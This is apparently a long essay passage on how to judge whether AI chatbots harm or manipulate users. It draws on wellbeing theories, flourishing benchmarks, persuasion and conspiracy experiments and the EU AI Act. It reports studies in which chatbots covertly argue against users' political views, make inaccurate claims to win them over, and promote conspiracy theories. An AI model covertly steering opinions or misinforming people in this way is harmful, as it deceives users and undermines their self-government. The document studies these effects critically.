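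Alexandrova doesn't think that scientists should give up claims about what benefits or harms people. Without such claims, a researcher could report that a chatbot had changed how people sleep, feel and spend their evenings, but not that it had done them good or harm. She worries that researchers may impose values on people who reasonably reject them, or fail to notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She proposes that they state these judgements openly, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people concerned if they are.

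By her standard, the charge against the chatbot trials is only partly fair. The trials don't force anyone to accept a view of the good life, and several of their measures rest on judgements that hardly anyone disputes, such as that depression is bad. The charge is stronger against the dependence scale, because a devoted user might well dispute the judgement behind it, and the word "dependence" makes that judgement easy to miss. It is also stronger when a paper's summary describes a score as a benefit or a harm without explaining why.

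Knox and colleagues are more open about their values than most. They list the harms they have in mind, including reduced autonomy, deception and "reduced connection with the non-digital physical world", and say the list is provisional. A housebound reader who loves her online life can see exactly where she disagrees with them, which would be harder with a combined wellbeing score. But the list could still be wrong, and they included a trait of AI companions whenever their own team found it plausibly harmful. They state their values, as Alexandrova demands, but don't consult the people affected, which she also demands.

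### Validated scales

Defenders of the scales can reply that psychologists have tested them for decades on thousands of people. The scales also rely on real people, whereas the ideal adviser in the previous section is hypothetical. These people report their own feelings, and nobody tells them what to answer. Researchers can also announce in advance which scales they will use, so they can't pick the one that gives the result they wanted. Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both registered their plans beforehand.

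Validation is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers make up their results, but a weaker answer to the charge about values. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, checked each scale with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. Psychologists also check whether scores on a new scale correlate with scores on related ones. A scale can pass both tests while measuring something harmless. A scale made up of statements about needing one's husband would probably have a high alpha, but that wouldn't show that marriage is bad for people. Alexandrova and the philosopher Daniel Haybron have criticised psychologists for relying on such correlations while avoiding the question of what wellbeing is.

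Researchers could also test the value judgements with little extra work. Before a trial, they could show participants each scale and ask, "If your score went up, would that be good for you, bad for you, or neither?" They could also ask how big a change would have to be to matter. Few people would probably care about a difference of 0.03 points in loneliness. The researchers could then report one result using their own view of which direction is worse and another using each participant's view. If the results matched, the objection that the researchers had imposed their values would be much weaker for that scale. Otherwise, readers would know how many participants had been judged by a standard they didn't share.

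The timing would matter, as it did for Dana. Someone who already spends every evening with a companion chatbot may approve of needing it because she has come to need it, so researchers would do better to ask people before they start using one. They could also improve the contact scale by asking how many friends a person would like to hear from as well as how many she does. A drop from five friends to two would then count against the chatbot if she wanted five, without anyone else having to decide how many friends she should have.

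Suppose Walter had answered these questions before he downloaded the app, and had said he would be glad to see fewer people. A year later he sees fewer people, is no lonelier or more depressed, sleeps well, and is doing fine on every scale he accepted. A researcher who still thinks the chatbot has harmed him can't appeal to his feelings or wishes, and has to argue that human company is good for him whether he wants it or not.

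## Lists of objective goods

Anyone who thinks human company is good for Walter whether or not he wants it is relying on an objective-list account of wellbeing. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit suggested that the good things on such a list might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things might include being betrayed, deceived or manipulated, and losing one's liberty or dignity.

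With such a list, a researcher can call a user badly off even if she is content. Suppose a chatbot confirms a woman's false belief in a plot, and she cuts off her sister and her oldest friends because she thinks they are part of it. A year later she is calm, doesn't feel lonely, and is grateful to the chatbot. The chatbot would pass any test that relied on her approval, and probably one that used a loneliness scale. If knowledge and friendship are good for people regardless of what they want, the chatbot has harmed her, because she holds a false belief and has lost her friends over it.

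Parfit lists being manipulated among the things that are bad for a person, which creates a problem for a harm-based test of manipulation. If being manipulated is bad for a person in itself, all manipulation does some harm, and asking about harm no longer helps to distinguish it from other influence. For the test to help, researchers have to leave manipulation off the list and check how the influence affected the other goods.

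Guy Fletcher gave a later defence in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013). His list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He answers the complaint that any such list is arbitrary by arguing that every theory of wellbeing has to stop explaining somewhere. A hedonist also has a list, with pleasure as the only item, and can't say much more about why pleasure belongs on it. That is a fair answer to hedonists, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between lists. Knowledge is on Parfit's list but not on Fletcher's, so the two could lead to different verdicts on a user who is happy and has kept all her friends but is mistaken about the world.

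### The capability approach

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an approach that protects what people are able to do without requiring them to do it. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat. In Sen's terms, a person's functionings are the things she actually does or is, and her capabilities are her real opportunities to achieve them. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list because he thinks public discussion should determine which capabilities to include.

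London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this approach into a formal account of when an AI system benefits someone. They start with three sets:

- *Q* contains all the lives open to a person, given her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in.
- *Q\** contains the lives in *Q* that keep her at or above a minimum level of every basic capability.
- *M* contains the lives in *Q* that are best by her own considered goals. A life belongs in *M* if no other available life is at least as good on every goal and better on one.

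An interaction is permissible only if it leaves the user at least one life in *Q\** and, for every life that was in *M*, something at least as good for each of her goals. A system benefits her meaningfully if it improves her basic capabilities or gives her better ways to pursue her own plans. Merely adding an option is a weak benefit, and for many people a voice-controlled music speaker does only that.

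The same framework separates justified from unjustified paternalism. London and Heidari describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train when he meant to go uptown, and a friend who pulls him off. They think this is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if informed, the man is missing a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and the burden on him is proportionate. Paternalism that fails any of these conditions is unjustified.

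Their main example of unjustified paternalism is a monitoring system that one person buys out of concern for another's safety, when the person it watches cares more about privacy. To see how the formal condition works, suppose Ruth, who is 80, rates living without a monitor at 5 for safety and 9 for privacy, and living with one at 8 for safety and 3 for privacy. Neither life is better on both goals, so both are in *M*. If her son installs the monitor and she can't refuse it, none of her remaining options is as good for privacy as living without one. He has wronged her even though she is safer and still above every minimum.

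This approach limits paternalism better than a plain list does, because its list sets only a minimum and the person decides the rest. By its standard, Walter needs only to be able to join the choir, whether or not he does. If a year of talking only to a chatbot made him worse at getting on with people, that loss of ability would count against the chatbot even if he never noticed it.

But the framework is less useful for judging persuasion. London and Heidari treat information as a resource, so a chatbot that hid from Walter that the choir welcomes beginners would be deceiving him about his options, while one that only reminded him how tired he gets would leave his options unchanged. The model also holds a person's values fixed, leaving changes in values to later work, so it can't be used to judge Bob's conversion, which changed his values. And since the model relies on "well-informed, considered"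 life plans, applying it raises the same difficulty of saying what an informed Walter would want.

### Positive alignment

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. The team, which includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants developers to build systems that are safe and actively support human flourishing. They identify four families of theories about the good life, based on objective lists, happiness, desire and virtue, and recommend drawing on all four.

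They recognise the danger of paternalism. A system could contain hidden values, push users towards them and present this as kindness. They propose letting users and communities choose the goals. One person might want a model that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise a model to hold her to her long-term plans. They call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition".

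Some of their technical suggestions make that line hard to maintain. They propose memory systems that put a user's "long-term projects and reflective values" ahead of impulsive requests. If Walter said last spring that he would like to sing again, and tonight he asks for a film, the system has to decide which of these reflects his long-term projects. His general consent to guidance doesn't determine how much weight the earlier remark should have.

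### Who chooses the goods, and who grades

Several benchmarks score models against lists of goods. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the company Gloo directed. The benchmark has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith.

The first six come from work by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his main domains because nearly everyone wants them and because people value them for their own sake, and he added financial stability as a support for the others. Gloo added faith after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to flourish in other ways. That finding supports treating faith as a cause of flourishing rather than a component of it, which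 is how VanderWeele treats religious community. Hilliard and colleagues also note that communion with God is often central to what religious people mean by flourishing. This is a better reason for including faith, but it applies only to those people, while the faith score counts towards every model's total. BigDATAwire quotes Gloo's chief executive as saying that such benchmarks help to serve "the faith and flourishing ecosystem".

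Some questions have an answer key. For many of the character questions, the key reflects "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", with items such as whether it is clearly wrong to help a friend escape from prison. AI models acting as experts grade the open questions with a weighted checklist. An answer earns 5 points for matching at least three quarters of a dimension's principles and 1 point for strongly encouraging or persuading the user to act in line with the dimension. It loses 100 points if it promotes harmful behaviour. A developer who trained a model on this checklist would therefore reward it for steering people towards the listed goods, although the checklist also gives a point for sensitivity to different values and circumstances.

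Two models from the first results show how much depends on the weights:

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 57 | 71 |
| Relationships | 74 | 67 |
| Faith | 40 | 42 |
| Finances | 88 | 79 |
| Happiness | 69 | 64 |
| Meaning | 63 | 67 |
| Health | 80 | 74 |
| Plain average | **67.3** | 66.3 |
| Average with character and meaning counted double | 65.7 | **66.9** |

GPT-4.1 is better for human flourishing if all seven goods count equally, and Claude is better if character and meaning count twice as much as the other goods. No one could tell from the models' answers which weighting is right.

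Both models score 65 under the benchmark's own method, a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root so that a high score in one dimension can't make up for a low score in another. Suppose a hermit scores 9 out of 10 for happiness, health and meaning but 1 for relationships, while his brother scores 6 for all four. The hermit has the higher plain average, 7 to 6, but his brother has the higher geometric mean, 6 to 5.2. A researcher who picks the geometric mean has also decided that a balanced life is better than a lopsided one, which monks and many artists would dispute.

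The company Building Humane Technology wrote the eight principles behind another benchmark, HumaneBench. They include respecting users' attention, fostering healthy relationships and putting long-term wellbeing first. In Rumage's *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (2025), a co-developer says, "This is our view on what being humane means", and adds that other cultures might want something different.

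ImpactBench, a newer project led by researchers at MIT, the University of Southern California, Berkeley and the Psychology of Technology Institute, involves more people in deciding what counts as good for users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that it contains 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks, each marked in advance as beneficial or harmful. Clinicians, teachers and people with relevant experience can propose more measures. An AI model grades simulated conversations, and human experts check a sample.

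MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the project imposes no single weighting and lets readers concentrate on the areas they care about. When the team varied the weights, some models with neighbouring ranks changed places. The majority of experts on an outside panel agreed with the AI grader in 83.3 per cent of cases. The experts agreed much less with one another, scoring between 0.12 and 0.54, depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A single grade can therefore hide a dispute about whether a chatbot treated someone well.

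### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton thought that whatever is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware of the facts. He wrote in *Facts and Values* (1986) that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If Walter joined the choir, understood everything it offered him, and felt nothing for the music or the people, it would be strange to insist that his evenings there were good for him.

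Fletcher can accept this case. Friendship partly consists in caring about someone, and achievement partly consists in pursuing a goal, so nobody can have either while feeling indifferent to it. The choir would have given Walter company but no friends. Parfit suggested a related compromise, on which it is best for a person both to have good things and to want them. On that view, pushing Walter to attend rehearsals does little for him unless he comes to enjoy them.

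These replies deal with goods that a person has but doesn't care about, while Railton's worry also applies to goods that a person lacks and doesn't miss. Fletcher's list implies that Walter's life is missing something if he has no friends, even if he has never wanted any. Railton could agree if Walter would come to love the choir after some awkward weeks, provided that a fully informed Walter would want this for himself. They would disagree about a man who could make friends, knows exactly what friendship is like, and still prefers to do without it. A list theorist has to say that this man is missing out, but it is hard to see what could convince him of that.

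The list theorist can add that judging what is good for someone does not give others permission to interfere with him. As with Hausman's rules of thumb, citing friendship to object when a chatbot talks Walter out of joining the choir is less intrusive than rewarding a chatbot for talking him into it. But a harm-based test with friendship on its list could pass a chatbot that got him to join by making him feel guilty about his neighbour, as long as he made friends.

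Adding autonomy to the list is meant to prevent this by letting each person choose a mix of the other goods. It works only if autonomy has a great deal of weight. If autonomy always outweighs the other goods, they make no difference once Walter has decided to stay at home. Otherwise, somebody has to decide when friendship outweighs autonomy.

Protecting autonomy can also mean refusing what a person asks for. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model gave a simulated user a balanced way to think about a job offer. When the user pressed for a definite answer, the model told them to turn the job down. MIT Media Lab presents this as a failure to support the user's own reasoning. Many people would agree, particularly if the user were as impressionable as Dana. But an adult who has heard both sides and wants a blunt opinion could reasonably find it patronising if the chatbot kept declining to give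 one.

### A list that most traditions share

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that organisations could rely on values that recur across many cultures, such as physical and mental safety and the ability to form relationships, act on one's own decisions, find meaning in life and belong to a moral community. They concede that some traditions rank collective stability or institutional authority above these values, and that people interpret even the shared values differently. Most of the values are abilities, so the list shares some advantages of the capability approach.

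A short list of this kind weakens the charge of paternalism, because fewer people will reject the standard applied to them. It is a reasonable basis for condemning a chatbot that isolates people or frightens them into obedience, but it settles few of the hard cases. Dana could be safe, have relationships and run her own life in either country. The woman who believes in the plot has lost her friends, which counts against her chatbot, but the list doesn't include true beliefs, and the plot may be how she makes sense of her life.

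Wide agreement also does least to answer the charge of paternalism where that charge is strongest. VanderWeele chose goods that nearly everyone wants. For people who want them, a researcher could reach the same verdict from their own desires, without an objective list. The list changes the verdict only for the few who don't want them, such as the hermit, and telling him that most people value company gives him no new reason to think it would be good for him.

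A list that most traditions could accept would also have to leave out faith and could include only the basics of character, because people who agree that friendship is good still disagree about God and about what a decent person owes to strangers.

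## Political and moral persuasion

A chatbot can change how someone votes, or what she thinks she owes to strangers, without noticeably affecting her own life. A harm-based test measures whether she ended up worse off, so in such cases it has very little evidence to use. Most of the effects fall on other people, and anyone who says the new opinion is itself bad for her has usually taken a side on the question she changed her mind about.

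### Helen and Martin

In a field experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot quietly argued against people's views on universal basic income. The instructions for arguing for and against a basic income are close to a perfect matched pair, because the researchers generated both from one template and changed only the words for the stance. When a conversation turned to a subject such as jobs or taxes, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two on its assigned side "as a natural continuation, not a lecture".

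Suppose such a chatbot moves Helen, who opposes a basic income, ten points to the left, and Martin, who supports one, ten points to the right. Neither notices, and both are content with their new opinions.

Suppose a chatbot secretly moves two users' opinions in opposite directions, and the users differ in no other way. A test could find that the chatbot harmed only one of them, but whoever gives that verdict must think one of the two opinions is worse. It could find that the chatbot harmed both, but then the harm must come from something their conversations had in common, such as the secrecy, which makes it process harm. Or it could find that the chatbot harmed neither, in which case a company could do the same to millions of people and pass.

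A user's financial interests may not show whether political persuasion harmed them. Suppose Helen is rich and would pay for the policy through her taxes, while Martin is poor and would receive $1,500 a month. The chatbot would then have moved both of them against their financial interests. But people often vote against their financial interests on principle, and many would resent a researcher who counted that as a mistake. The financial loss from changing one vote is also tiny. If Martin's vote had a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter, changing it would cost him about a fifth of a cent a year on average.

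In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran a similar comparison during real election campaigns. Their Canadian and Polish prompts gave the same instructions for both sides, with blanks for the candidates' names. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely participants were to say they would vote for a candidate after an AI argued for that candidate than after it argued for the opponent.

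| Election | More left-leaning candidate | More right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris +3.1 | Trump +2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney +8.4 | Poilievre +9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Trzaskowski +9.5 | Nawrocki +6.3 |

These figures cannot show that the AI harmed the Canadians it moved towards Carney and helped those it moved towards Poilievre, or the reverse.

### When a new opinion is costly

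Some changes of mind do affect a person's life, especially moral ones. A chatbot might convince an accountant that she has to report her employer's fraud, and she might lose her job as a result. Under a test based on income or mood, her loss would count as harm and therefore as a sign of manipulation, even if she was right to report the fraud. A chatbot might also persuade a man that he owes his elderly mother nothing. He gets his weekends back and feels fine, so the same test would show no harm. He could count as worse off on a list of goods that includes virtue, as Fletcher's does, but only after somebody has decided that neglecting his mother is wrong.

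Charity raises the same problem on a small scale. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. If welfare is measured only in money, the AI harmed its users three times as much as the fundraisers did. Few people would accept that conclusion, because they think helping children in need is worth the money.

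People who change their political views can also lose friends or, in extreme cases, their freedom. A harm-based test can include those losses, but they depend heavily on how others react. Under such a test, a chatbot that persuaded someone in a town of slaveholders to oppose slavery would count as having harmed her.

### How opinion would have drifted anyway

Researchers could try to avoid judging a user's opinions by asking how those opinions would have developed without the AI, as the natural-shifts objective does for tastes. But campaigns, newspapers, employers, relatives and other chatbots also shape political opinions. If Helen would otherwise have spent the autumn watching one party's advertisements, the views treated as neutral for her would depend on how much that party spent. In a country with a censored press, the same baseline would favour the opinions the government promoted.

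Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so whether persuasive AI leaves citizens better informed depends on what it displaces. Comparing AI with existing advocacy is a sensible way to judge how well informed people are, but it doesn't make the existing mix of advocacy a fair standard for what they should believe.

Other baselines also require researchers to make choices. In a pilot on a different subject, Velez and colleagues compared a chatbot that praised social media with one that gave a balanced account of its pros and cons, and found a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Their main experiment instead used a chatbot with no instruction about basic income as the baseline. A balanced account may itself change people's minds, and someone has to decide which arguments to include and how much space to give each. A control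 group can show how opinions would have changed without the persuasion, but researchers need a separate argument for why that change deserves protection.

### How far AI moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. On average, the persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than only telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. For GPT-4o, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained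 a month later.

The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. The researchers estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. This count is the closest the study comes to measuring harm, but it doesn't show whether people believed the claims or were worse off for hearing them. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model told to fabricate information became less accurate but no more persuasive.

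Lin and colleagues' American experiment found smaller effects, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI, which moved their preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of that shift remained after a month. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with an AI advocating for her.

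The experiment measured preferences and voting intentions, neither of which shows whether a voter is better or worse off. One sample reply comes closer to a recognisable loss. An AI arguing for Trump offered to explore with someone why "your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". That is true of nearly every voter, and staying at home would save an hour. The person would lose a say in a shared decision, which few wellbeing scales would register. (On average, talking to the rival candidate's AI did not make people significantly less likely to vote.)

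For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

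These experiments do not directly measure harm either, but they give a reason to distrust users' approval. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. A researcher who asked these people whether the conversation had benefited them could therefore end up crediting the AI for false claims.

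All this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss politics with a persuasive AI. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when the persuasion is hidden in everyday use. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month for everyone, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The hidden persuasion Velez and colleagues tested was sparse. The AI brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of everyday conversations, and those contained a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

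The low figure is reassuring about how much influence such a campaign would have, but it doesn't show how much harm that influence did, because the researchers measured only opinions and what people thought of the chatbot. Users in the hidden group were slightly more likely than those in the control group to call it biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. These complaints are about how the chatbot treated them, and they could be justified even if the users' new opinions were better than their old ones.

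### False beliefs

The two directions are not always equivalent. In the conspiracy experiments mentioned in connection with Bob, arguing for a theory usually meant arguing for something false. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of these theories as false and 2 per cent as true. The results below are for ordinary GPT-4o and show changes in belief on a 100-point scale.

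| Instruction to GPT-4o | Belief when it argued for the theory | Belief when it argued against | Share of claims false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, people rated the arguments of the AI that promoted the theory more highly and said it told them more that was new to them. Their approval was a poor guide to which AI had informed them. Accuracy is a much better guide, and judging it doesn't require a view about how anyone should live. After the experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

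A false belief may or may not harm the person who holds it. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, note that people prone to conspiracy theories are more likely to refuse vaccination. A chatbot that encourages such a theory can therefore make its user ill, which almost any standard of interests would count as harm. But someone whom a chatbot convinces that the moon landing was a hoax may live exactly as before. To say that the chatbot harmed him, a researcher has to treat knowledge as good for people in itself. It is easier to say only that the chatbot misinformed him, which makes no claim about his welfare.

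The accuracy standard also requires someone to know the truth. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. So soon after an event, investigators are still collecting evidence, and a chatbot can at best bring people's confidence into line with what is known so far. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), the researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists and left the model to work out what that consensus was. That may be reasonable for a well-studied question, but the judgment of accuracy then depends on the economists and on the model's reading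 of them.

There is no equivalent authority for values. Velez and colleagues' survey included the statement that every citizen "should be guaranteed enough income to live on", whether or not they work. A fact-checker can look up whether people worked less in a trial of basic income, but not whether someone who chooses not to work deserves support. Philosophers who believe in moral truths could say that one answer is correct, but a test that relied on their answer would favor either Helen's view or Martin's.

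### Truth, disclosure and balance

Requiring claims to be true is the most obvious alternative to judging political persuasion by whether it harms the user. People want accurate information whatever their politics. If Martin supports a basic income because he thinks it reduces poverty, a chatbot that invents a study showing the opposite turns him against a policy his own values favor. We can object to the invented study without deciding whether a basic income is good policy.

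A model can meet a factual standard and still build a misleading case out of true statements. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories even when it had to be accurate, though its remaining false claims may explain part of the increase. The standard would also affect one political side more than the other. Vargiu and Nai report that AIs promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied, even when instructed to be truthful. The side that breaks the standard more often will want to know who checks the claims, although this difference doesn't make the standard itself partisan.

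Disclosing the AI's aims would remove the secrecy in Helen's and Martin's conversations, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the persuasion. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). The source of an argument may matter less than its content. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories even when people think it is human. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that suspected political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it was arguing for the expert consensus and had instructions not to deceive anyone. Telling users about a model's leanings can therefore protect them from propaganda but also make them dismiss sound arguments. Disclosure also doesn't cover what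 happens during the conversation, since an AI can state its aim and then lie.

Treating the two sides equally is attractive because nobody has to decide which is right, but it is harder than it sounds. Velez and colleagues tried to make the favorable and hostile versions of their chatbot raise basic income equally often, but users assigned the favorable version encountered the subject in 3.0 conversations on average, compared with 1.8 for the hostile version. The favorable version often argued its case without mentioning any drawbacks, while the hostile one tended to acknowledge the policy's supposed benefits first. A developer would have to decide whether to equalize the instructions, the number of arguments, their accuracy or their effect. The developer would also have to decide which views qualify for equal treatment, since few people want a chatbot to give vaccine conspiracy theories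 the same time as the case for vaccines.

Even perfect balance would not help Helen and Martin, because the chatbot treated them equally by secretly working against both. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's public policy experiments, the AI argued for a policy with some participants and against it with others.

### Harm to collective decisions

Some political philosophers think that looking for a seriously harmed individual misses most of what is wrong with automated political influence. They use "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but can change what a large group does. Suppose hidden persuasion moved 1 per cent of voters from one side to the other in a referendum of ten million voters. It would change 100,000 votes and could overturn a majority of almost 200,000. Each of those voters would have at most a modest complaint.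 The more serious objection is that a few people would have gained the power to change the result, whichever way they used it.

This argument treats Helen and Martin alike without ranking their opinions. It is also much less open to the charge of paternalism, because it defends people's shared interest in governing themselves rather than each user's own good. And it applies even if all parties have equally persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) observe that in that case, the companies that build the models could still gain power, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

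Velez and colleagues' results suggest that this power is limited for now, at least when a company uses it secretly. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can test for it, and users may leave if they notice. But the philosophers' argument doesn't depend only on whether the persuasion works. If people suspect that an AI planted their opponents' opinions, they have less reason to listen to those opponents, and public debate suffers even if the suspicion is wrong. That harm is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

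A collective standard also misses wrongs to individuals. If a chatbot lies to a single voter in a district where her party always wins by 40 points, the lie doesn't affect the result, but she still has good reason to be angry. The standard is hard to apply to any one conversation, and it doesn't define how much influence is too much for a company, given that newspaper owners have always had some.

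The argument can also bring paternalism back. To repair public debate, a platform might promote reliable information whether or not its users want it, which philosophers call epistemic paternalism. Somebody would have to decide what counts as reliable, and if the platform decided, it would gain more of the power that the argument is against.

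## Legal standards of harm and of the vulnerable consumer

Regulators and judges have to decide cases even where people disagree about what makes a life go well. Legislators help by settling in advance which losses count, how serious a loss must be, and whose reactions to a practice matter. The main laws that apply to AI influence are the AI Act and the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law, in the EU, and the Federal Trade Commission Act and some recent state laws on companion chatbots in the United States.

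### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
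3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

The first two conditions describe process harm, and the fourth makes the ban a harm-based test. This test is broader than the ones researchers use because it also counts harm to other people. The ban could cover a chatbot that manipulated a man into attacking his neighbour, even if the man was no worse off. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

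Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The system must distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover physical, psychological and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority should consider its severity, context and cumulative effect, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone.

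This amounts to a short list of objective goods with a high threshold. Hardly anyone denies that serious damage to health or finances is bad for people, so the list imposes little. But it leaves out most of what people disagree about. Dana could argue that turning down the job abroad had cost her a great deal of money, but she would find it much harder to argue that she had lost a more interesting life, because neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly covers that kind of loss.

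Psychological harm is the least settled of the three. One of the guidelines' examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. Because suicidal behaviour is a grave harm by almost any standard, the example doesn't settle whether the dependence alone would be enough. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a companion app that uses a humanlike design to be more engaging, as long as it isn't likely to do serious harm.

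Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely and it isn't specific to a social or economic situation. A company that exploits lonely people may still violate Article 5(1)(a), but only if its methods are manipulative or deceptive. Lonely people therefore don't get the extra protection that the law gives people who are poor or disabled, even though companion apps appeal to lonely people in particular.

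The guidelines also exempt lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves. They add that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion is meant to benefit both sides. Openness and the ability to judge for oneself concern how a system influences people, but an authority that relied on who benefits would still need a standard for deciding what is in people's interests.

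Amendments to the Act in July 2026 dealt mainly with other matters, such as fake nude images and the timetable for high-risk systems.

### The average consumer

The AI Act's wording about distorted behaviour comes almost directly from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under the directive's general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. "Materially distort" means to appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes a "transactional decision" she would not have taken otherwise, such as buying a product or keeping a subscription.

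The directive does not require significant harm. If a shop tricks a customer into buying a kettle, the trick can be unfair even if the kettle serves her well. An authority compares what consumers decided with what they would have decided without the trick, and need not ask which decision was better for them. This makes the directive less paternalistic than a harm-based test, at least about what people should want.

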